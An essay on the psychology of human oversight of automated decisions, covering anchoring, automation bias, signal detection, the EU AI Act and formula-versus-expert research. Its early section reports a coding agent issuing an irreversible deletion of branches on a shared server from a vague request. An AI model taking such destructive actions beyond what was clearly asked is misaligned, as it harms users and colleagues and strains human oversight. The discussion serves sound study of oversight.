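# Can people oversee AI? What the psychology of judgement says about checking automated decisions

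## Human oversight and the psychology of judgement

Human oversight means giving a person the job of noticing and correcting an automated system's wrong decisions. A radiologist does this when checking a scan that software has already marked up. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring a system and intervening when it goes wrong, and they measure its success by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Whether people can do this well depends largely on how human judgement works. Psychologists, of whom Daniel Kahneman is the best known, have studied this in experiments since the 1950s.

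### A command waiting for approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as running commands or editing files. In this case, a programmer asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a software project in which people try out changes. Some are on the programmer's own machine and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those whose names fit a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the local branches.

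If the agent has to ask before it acts, a person sees a line of code on the screen and can approve or refuse it.

That prompt can help only if the programmer notices the part of the command that points to the shared server and knows better than the agent which branches colleagues still need. The programmer also needs time to read and think, and a refusal has to stop the deletion. From here on, "meaningful oversight" means that a person can notice a wrong decision and has the time and the power to change it.

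Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw a similar list from the philosophy of moral responsibility. Their effective overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An overseer whose stop button does not work lacks causal power. Time is not a separate condition in this account, but time pressure reduces both epistemic access and causal power, because a reviewer with a few seconds cannot find out what is going on or use an override option that lasts a split second. Ordinary procedures can also distort an overseer's intentions. For example, an overseer who must file a report after every override has a reason to let a doubtful output pass.

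Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the coding agent's plans. Most single commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove inattention. Plans also leave more room for differences of taste. Still, the gap makes it hard to argue that these users simply trust whatever the agent proposes.

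### Approving, watching, setting rules

A programmer who approves each decision at a prompt before it takes effect is a "human-in-the-loop", a term used in policy documents such as *Human Agency and Oversight*. A "human-on-the-loop" watches while the system runs and can step in. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who works this way, keeping three or four agent sessions open at once and looking at each when needed. The engineer returns to approving each step when the work affects other teams.

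People can also set rules beforehand and review the results afterwards, without intervening while the system runs. Claude Code lets an organisation list actions that the agent may never take, such as sending code to an outside address. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, leave agents working overnight and review the finished changes in the morning. This broader authority over whether and how to use a system is usually called "human-in-command".

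The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let more actions through without checking each one but interrupted the agent more often. Whether people seem to oversee the agent less or more as they gain experience therefore depends on whether one counts approvals or interruptions.

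### Heuristics and anchoring

Much of the psychology in this debate goes back to a 1969 seminar to which Kahneman invited a colleague, Amos Tversky. They later recalled that they began talking about errors of judgement straight after it (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). In the best-known result, a short *Science* article titled *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they proposed that people assess probabilities and quantities with a few heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but fail in predictable ways. They begin by comparing these heuristics to how people judge distance by eye. People rely partly on how sharp an object looks, which is a decent rule but leads them to overestimate distances in haze.

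The article covers three heuristics. With representativeness, people judge how likely something is by how well it fits a type. They think a shy, tidy man is probably a librarian, for example, although farmers far outnumber librarians. With availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, the heuristic most relevant to checking a machine, they start from a given value and adjust too little.

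In the classic demonstration of anchoring, experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65, even though the number had nothing to do with Africa. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

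A reviewer who sees an AI system's answer before forming a view is in a comparable position. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who reads a computer's risk score for a defendant along with the case file. A high score makes the judge more likely to find the defendant high-risk, partly because the judge now notices the facts that agree with it. The comparison is imperfect because a risk score normally carries some information and a wheel carries none, so moving towards the score can be sensible. But the judge also moves towards the score when it is wrong, and the judge is there to catch those errors.

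In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman reported that several of the errors persisted even when experimenters rewarded correct answers, so telling people who check automated decisions to try harder may achieve little. They also found that experienced researchers made the same kinds of error when they thought intuitively, although those with statistical training avoided the most elementary ones. How far this applies to experts working in their own field has long been disputed.

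### Two systems, and two kinds of error

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman described this research to a general audience using two characters: System 1, which is fast and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and takes effort. A reviewer uses System 1 to recognise a delete command as the sort they have approved fifty times today. Working out which branches the command's pattern will match takes System 2, which is easy to leave unused. Kahneman meant the names as a way of talking about thought, not as labels for two parts of the brain.

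Kahneman's last book, *Noise* (2021), written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, distinguishes two kinds of error in judgement. Suppose ten engineers each rate the danger of the same delete command from 0 to 100. If all ten ratings are too low, the engineers share a bias, an error in the same direction across judgements. If the ratings run from 5 to 90, they show noise, unwanted scatter among judgements of the same case, even if the average happens to be right. Both add to total error, but they need different remedies. Adding a second and third reviewer will average out some of the noise but won't reduce a bias that all three share.

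### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, quoted by Sterz and colleagues, defined it as the use of automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, which a scenario from Gaube and colleagues can illustrate. A hospital uses software that searches CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. Suppose the software highlights a healthy region, and a radiologist who could have recognised it as healthy orders treatment. This is an error of commission, which means acting on the machine's wrong advice. Now suppose the software leaves a real bleed unmarked and the radiologist passes the scan as clear. This is an error of omission, which means missing a problem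 because the machine did not flag it. Errors of omission are harder to prevent because nothing on the screen prompts the radiologist to look again.

Automation bias has a separate origin from Tversky and Kahneman's work, even though that definition uses the word "heuristic". Engineers and psychologists who studied pilots, nuclear plant operators and other people in charge of automatic equipment had worried for decades about what happens to attention when a machine does most of the work before they adopted the language of heuristics. Laboratory studies of automation bias followed. The two literatures therefore rest on separate evidence, and a failed replication in one does not weaken the other.

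They also differ in how they explain the mistake. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is highly reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. After a long run without bad consequences, people can develop what the automation researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call "learned carelessness". In that account, the operator has learned from experience that did not include the failure, and need not have misjudged a probability.

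People behave similarly with newer AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

### Hits and false alarms

A reviewer can fail by letting bad items through or by stopping good ones, and a fair measure has to count both. The usual tool is signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs. The table shows results for an invented reviewer who checks 1,000 commands, 25 of them dangerous.

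| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command (25) | Hit: 21 | Miss: 4 |
| Harmless command (975) | False alarm: 156 | Correct pass: 819 |

The hit rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer stops, here 21 out of 25, or 84%. The false alarm rate is the share of good items that the reviewer stops, here 156 out of 975, or 16%. (Textbooks call the last cell a "correct rejection", which is confusing because the reviewer has approved the item.) Of this reviewer's 177 stops, 156 are mistakes, even though both rates look respectable, because harmless commands are so much more common than harmful ones.

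The two rates come from a worked example about a memory test in *Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia article (Wixted, 2026). The second participant in the example has a hit rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 50%. Averaging the percentage of correct answers on each kind of item gives 84% for the first participant and 74% for the second, who therefore looks worse. On the theory's standard assumptions, though, the two can tell the items apart about equally well, and the second just needs less evidence before saying yes. A reviewer can likewise raise the hit rate by stopping more commands of every kind, and will reach 100% by stopping them all.

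This is why one can conclude little from a hit rate alone. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and 143 of them refused it, a hit rate of 13.6%. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automatic check, and its announcement doesn't include a false alarm rate for the testers. Excessive caution about good commands could hardly explain such a low hit rate. But without the false alarm rate, it is unclear whether the testers could not tell the dangerous command from the others or had stopped looking for a reason to refuse.

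### Which findings have held up

Anchoring has been replicated. In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories repeated the same 13 experiments, ran four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 participants and found large effects. Its anchors were true statements, such as that a certain distance is longer than 1,500 miles. The results are therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than the effect of a random number from a wheel of fortune, but they are more relevant to a machine's suggestion, which usually contains some information too.

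Research on social priming has fared badly. It claimed that slight cues, such as words to do with old age, change how people behave without their knowledge, and Kahneman gave it a chapter in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck*, Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan (2017) assessed the statistical strength of the studies behind that chapter and argued that the research had gone badly wrong. Kahneman conceded the point in a comment under their post, writing that the effects "cannot be as large and as robust as my chapter suggested". Mind Hacks reproduces the passage in *The Social Priming Studies in "Thinking Fast and Slow"* (2017), and Retraction Watch's *I placed too much faith in underpowered studies* takes its title from the same comment. An underpowered study has too few participants to detect an effect dependably, and the 1974 article had already warned that researchers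 put too much faith in small samples.

The priming effects that failed to replicate do limited damage, because no argument about human oversight depends on them. Sherman and Rivers (2021) note in *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming* that other priming effects are robust. System 1 and System 2 are a vocabulary, so no single experiment could refute them, whether or not the vocabulary is useful. Automation bias is well documented, but Bengio and colleagues caution that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. An estimate of the bias from one setting is therefore a poor guide to its size in another.

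### Five views

People who know this research still disagree about what role the programmer at the prompt should have. One view is that a person must check any decision with serious consequences for others, because people can take account of unusual circumstances and be held responsible for the result. A rival view, which grew out of comparisons between experts and simple statistical rules, is that the algorithm should decide wherever it makes fewer errors than people do, since overrides will then tend to make decisions worse. Many of those who study pilots and operators hold that people are poor monitors of reliable machines, and that even a conscientious person will fail at a job that consists of waiting for rare failures. Defenders of skilled judgement reply that people with long practice in work that has regular patterns and gives prompt feedback recognise trouble quickly and are often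 right. A fifth view is that once agents act faster than anyone can read, people should stop approving single actions and instead check samples, plans and rules.

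## The case for requiring a human check

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan because the applicant's income fell for eight months last year. The applicant was on parental leave and is now back at work on full pay. Supporters of a legally required human check think someone at the bank should be able to notice this, or hear it from the applicant, and reverse the refusal. They also think someone should be accountable for a wrong refusal, and that a machine alone should not decide who gets a loan, a job or bail.

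Governments have accepted much of this. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, recognised human oversight as a critical part of AI governance in its 2019 AI Principles, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. The European Union then made it a legal requirement. The European Commission argues in *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or benefits claimant has lost out unfairly.

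### Accuracy and other reasons

The most obvious reason for requiring a human check is that it sometimes prevents mistakes. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child-welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, and people who intervened when their autonomous car was getting into danger. If preventing mistakes were the only reason, the case for a human check would depend entirely on whether it reduced the total number of errors.

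Other reasons for requiring a human check can't be counted this way. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reviews research on what people expect when a human is involved. People assume that a doctor can explain a diagnosis and that a person will consider their individual circumstances. They also find it easier to imagine talking a person out of a decision, and they expect someone to be accountable if things go wrong.

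The right to contest a decision serves accuracy, because appeals correct mistakes, but it also gives applicants a hearing, even if they lose. Accountability requires someone whom others can question, discipline or sue, and nobody can do that to software. The argument from dignity goes furthest, holding that a decision that changes someone's life should come from a being who can understand what it means to that person. On this argument, a machine would be the wrong judge even if it made fewer errors than people.

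Some of this thinking appears in European law. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, points out that the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention to fairness in rulings on air passenger data and credit scores. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that the Act's oversight rules may reflect a choice to accept some human error so that people keep the power to decide.

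### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act divides duties between a "provider", which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer", which uses it. When an employer buys software to sort job applications, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include this kind of software and many systems that score exams, rate borrowers or assist in robotic surgery.

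The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* is addressed mainly to providers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. A provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

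The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of their own possible automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
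- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For the employer's recruiter, this might mean knowing that the software handles career breaks badly and having a way to put a rejected applicant back on the list.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems.

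Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Together, the two articles cover most of what meaningful oversight needs. Neither mentions time to think, though "support" could include it.

These duties do not apply yet. The original Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A system already on the market by then falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

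The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to have complied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no official standard for satisfying Article 14.

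### Human involvement in more than name

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

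The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every output. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the test is whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one. If a bank's loan officers refuse practically everyone with a low score, the score itself can count as an automated decision, even though the officers are free to decide otherwise.

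A bank could therefore satisfy the AI Act and still breach the GDPR. It could buy a system with a working override, train its staff and warn them about automation bias, but they could still go on following the score. It is unclear how much human involvement is enough, and Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

The European Data Protection Supervisor checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) advises organisations to presume that a system is deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations, and to design the oversight accordingly. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating.

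### Is awareness enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. They found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. An overseer may equally suffer from confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) or algorithm aversion (avoiding an algorithm even when it outperforms the alternative). Warning overseers against trusting the machine too much could make algorithm aversion worse.

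They also argue that Article 14 puts the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few, because it makes only the software company responsible for awareness of automation bias. Research links this bias to screen design, but also to tiredness, workload and training. The software company controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer decides whether a recruiter has forty applications to check in a day or four hundred.

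A provider may well conclude that a paragraph about automation bias in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law should require more, because Article 14 demands that oversight be effective, and they argue that deployers share the duty through Article 26(2). Their reading is plausible, but no court has tested it. The underlying doubt is whether telling recruiters about automation bias changes what they do when they are tired. Experimenters have tested such warnings directly.

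Enforcement would be difficult too. One wrong decision isn't proof of automation bias, since people also make mistakes for other reasons. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might look at what overseers were told and at time stamps that show how long they spent on each case.

People sometimes disagree about whether a machine made an error, which makes it hard to say that its overseer deferred to one. Laux and Ruschemeier adapt an example in which a provider promises that its hiring software will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The software then invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the provider's threshold, but an employer might still consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law does not rely on a fixed threshold of this kind.

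They propose that the coming standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. This would let the requirements change with the evidence without an amendment to the Act.

### What organisations wrongly assume about overseers

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions behind human oversight that it considers false or too optimistic. Two are about the technology, such as the assumption that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. Others are about how machines affect people: that automation does not influence human judgement, that explanations improve oversight, and that people and machines together do better than either alone. The rest are mostly about the overseer's position, and for these the EDPS draws on cases where public services went wrong.

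One assumption behind requiring a human check is that overseers have authority. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The case for a human check also assumes that overseers have workable means of overriding the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. The rules allowed advisers to change the category, but they had too many clients, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

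Organisations also assume that overseers know what to do and want to do it. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret a tool that rates the risk of severe partner violence. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Employees were supposed to validate the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers set targets for the number issued.

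The EDPS chose these cases because oversight failed in them, so they cannot show how often it fails. They are also better evidence about management than about human psychology. An Australian official with a quota to meet may not have trusted the computer at all. A supporter of human checks can reasonably reply that these agencies never gave their overseers a fair chance, and that Articles 14 and 26 are meant to provide one.

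### Recruiters and bankers with biased advice

The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, experimentally tested whether overseers prevent discrimination when they have the power to say no. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. In a test of work, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In a test of trustworthiness, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much of the proceeds to give back.

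The researchers then trained models to predict how well an applicant would do. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made twelve choices between two applicants. 460 had no AI advice, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

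Participants with the fair AI were no more likely to follow the advice than participants with the generic one. Both groups followed it loosely, choosing an applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more than people who had no AI.

The advice still affected whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the one for Germans remained. With the generic AI, participants favoured men and again discriminated against Italians.

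Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits the low rate of agreement, but it understates the harm done by the generic AI. Participants ignored the advice too often to benefit from its accuracy, yet still followed it enough that their preference for women became a preference for men. Their own stated preferences for certain types of applicant influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

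The experiment is a hard test for human oversight in one respect, because the professionals saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic software used and could not discover, for example, that someone had been on parental leave. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they could add something by judging an applicant's particular situation. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The results are therefore strong evidence against expecting professionals to filter out a model's bias simply because they have the last word, but weaker evidence about a loan officer who can telephone the applicant.

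### If overseers correct few errors

If overseers rarely correct errors, the argument from accuracy fails, at least for routine checks of every decision. The argument from the right to contest is stronger. Someone who appeals has already picked out the case that needs attention and usually brings information the software lacked, so the reviewer doesn't have to find one bad decision among hundreds of good ones. But appeals help only people who know that something has gone wrong. An applicant whom hiring software ranks two-hundredth may never suspect an error, and a patient with an undetected bleed on a brain scan can't challenge a result they don't know is wrong.

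Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Blaming the Polish adviser for a wrong category would have been unfair, and it would have protected the managers who forbade changes. It makes more sense to hold accountable whoever chose the system and set the workload, and that does not require a person to approve each decision.

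Dignity is the reason for a human check that depends least on error rates, but it requires more than a person's presence. A loan officer who reads the file and thinks about the applicant gives that person human consideration, even if the decision is wrong, while one who clicks through a refusal in four seconds does not. If real consideration leads to more wrong refusals than the software would have made, it harms other applicants. People who value dignity above accuracy should say how many extra errors they would accept.

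Article 14 fits these other reasons poorly, because its stated purpose is to reduce risks. In-Mind criticises the Act for concentrating on risk reduction, for which the evidence is limited, and overlooking explanation and the chance to contest a decision.

### Trust that the check has not earned

A human check can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. In-Mind describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI tool, DocBot, to plan treatment. One applies its plans automatically, and at the other doctors review them. Most patients would probably prefer the second. But suppose DocBot is right in 90% of cases and the doctors, on their own, in 80%. The doctors may not be able to tell which of DocBot's plans are wrong, and if they can't, patients at the second hospital feel safer without getting better treatment. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people accept AI more readily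 when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that the human reduces the risks.

The organisations that build and buy these systems can share this confidence, and the EDPS warns that they may neglect testing because they expect people to catch errors. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. IBM relied on oncologists to spot the errors, but many lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it. Ben Green, who surveyed policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, argues that such policies can lend legitimacy to faulty systems.

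One answer is to test the overseers as well as the software. The Parliament Magazine calls for the AI Act to require this. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", although they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A bank could run a simple version by slipping some refusals it knows to be wrong into its loan officers' ordinary work, then counting how many wrong refusals and how many sound ones the officers reverse.

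## The case for letting the algorithm decide

Suppose a bank's lending software decides 1,000 applications and gets 900 of them right. Loan officers review every decision and correct half of the 100 mistakes, but they also reverse 80 of the 900 correct decisions, fewer than one in ten. Their review raises the number of mistakes from 100 to 130.

Some psychologists expect most overrides to turn out like this. They think human judgement is weaker than the software's, and that the bank would do better to let the software decide and have its experts work on improving it. Kahneman took this view. In *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, Relihan reports that he said in 2018 that people and machines can work together "provided that machines have the last word". He argued that people override too often, and that they do so on biased and noisy impressions. He would keep a person only as a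 fail-safe. For example, a bank employee could stop a loan after noticing that the approved borrower had a past arrest for fraud, but Kahneman expected such cases to be rare.

### Experts against formulas

The evidence goes back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. Burgess looked at 21 facts about each offender, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

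In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing two ways of making predictions. In clinical prediction, a person weighs up the facts in their head. In statistical or "mechanical" prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one of those studies. Meehl had originally counted one study as favouring the experts, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.

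The experts often had more information than the algorithm. In one study, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after reading their test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page form, and then interviewing them. An equation used only each student's school record and one aptitude test. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

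Grove and Meehl also summarise a much larger review of 136 studies of medical diagnosis, parole, business failure, success in training and other outcomes. They counted a difference only if it was big enough to matter in practice, for example a hit rate of 60% against 50%. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. Experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. More experience did not help them catch up, and the eight studies in which they did better had nothing obvious in common.

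*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than human judgement. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

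How much this counts against human oversight depends partly on how one interprets the ties. Grove and Meehl would count them in favour of the formula because it is usually cheaper. But someone who wants a person involved for the sake of a fair hearing could point out that in those 64 studies, using a person's judgement meant little or no loss of accuracy.

The studies also compared people's predictions with a formula's. They were not designed to test a person, such as a loan officer, who sees the formula's answer and may change it. Grove and Meehl reject the compromise of "using both", because someone still has to turn the facts about a particular patient into one prediction. If the formula points to release and the psychiatrist recommends detention, the decision can follow only one of them.

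### Replacing experts with models of themselves

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) found that a model built to imitate an expert's judgements could be more accurate than the expert. The study used the results of 861 psychiatric patients on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that produces 11 scores. Hospitals had diagnosed each patient as psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic, using only the scores.

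Goldberg then fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings, without using the hospitals' diagnoses, to predict how that psychologist would rate a patient. Yet 86% of these equations predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnosis, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their equations. When Goldberg fitted each equation to a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72% of the equations still predicted better than the psychologists.

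The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently from one day to the next. The equation keeps the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores and drops the day-to-day variation. It also drops any real insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores mean something only in combination. Goldberg wrote the trade-off as an equation:

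model's advantage = *G* × *Re* × (1 − *Rs*) − *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²)

*Re* is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and *G* is how closely the model of the psychologist agrees with that best sum. *Rs* is how well the model reproduces the psychologist's own ratings, and *C* measures the valid insight that the model misses. For the average psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *Re* 0.46, *Rs* 0.77 and *C* 0.08. The first term, the gain from consistency, is therefore about 0.07, and the second, the loss of insight, is a little under 0.05. The average psychologist's inconsistency reduced accuracy by more than this extra insight improved it.

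Goldberg also found that averaging the psychologists' ratings reduced noise without removing the psychologists. The average of all 29 ratings had a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical model, and modelling this average did not improve it. But averaging requires 29 people to read every file. A simple formula developed from earlier research reached 0.44, while the best individual psychologist reached only 0.39.

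### Random and equal weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, cast doubt on part of this explanation. If the models succeed because they capture how an expert weighs the facts, then random weights should do worse. Dawes and a colleague tested random weights on five data sets. They put all the facts on a common scale and decided in advance whether each should count for or against, but chose the size of each weight at random. The table gives the average correlations between the predictions and the true outcomes.

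| What people predicted | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Staff ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
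| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the experts' judgements, and equal weights beat both the models and the experts every time. So it hardly mattered how the experts weighted the facts, as long as they knew which facts counted and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

Dawes knew of one published exception. Forty-three loan officers tried to pick out which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, while models of their judgements were right 72% of the time. When Goldberg reanalysed the data after adjusting some lopsided figures, most of the models did better than the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

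Experts are still useful. Dawes thought they were "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did. Harford (2026) makes the same point in *The surprising power of simple predictions* about Dawes's formula for a happy relationship, which subtracts the number of fights from the number of times a couple has sex. Someone had to know that those were the things to count.

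Experts can easily miss how poorly they combine information, because their decisions affect the results they see. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that a table will tip badly, neglects it, and gets a bad tip. Similarly, an overseer who refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Bias squared plus noise squared

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* expresses the cost of inconsistency in a single equation. Mean squared error is a standard measure of total error: take the distance of each judgement from the true value, square it, and average the squares. It always equals the sum of two parts:

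mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. The equation holds because each error is the bias plus a deviation. Squaring that sum also produces a term that multiplies the two, but that term averages zero because the deviations do.

Suppose an insurance assessor estimates repair bills with a bias of 3 and noise of 4, in hundreds of pounds. For simplicity, assume half the estimates are 7 too high and half are 1 too low. The squared errors are 49 and 1, which average 25, the same as 3² + 4². A rule that is always 4 too high is more biased than the assessor, but its mean squared error is only 16. The rule would have less total error than the assessor as long as its bias stayed below 5.

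That result depends on squaring the errors, which treats one large error as worse than several small ones. If the insurer cares only about the average size of an error, the assessor and the rule tie at 4. Averaging the judgements of four assessors with the same bias and independent noise would also change the comparison, because their combined error would be 9 + 16/4, or 13, which is lower than the rule's. Goldberg's group of psychologists had a similar advantage over the typical model.

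### "Whenever possible"

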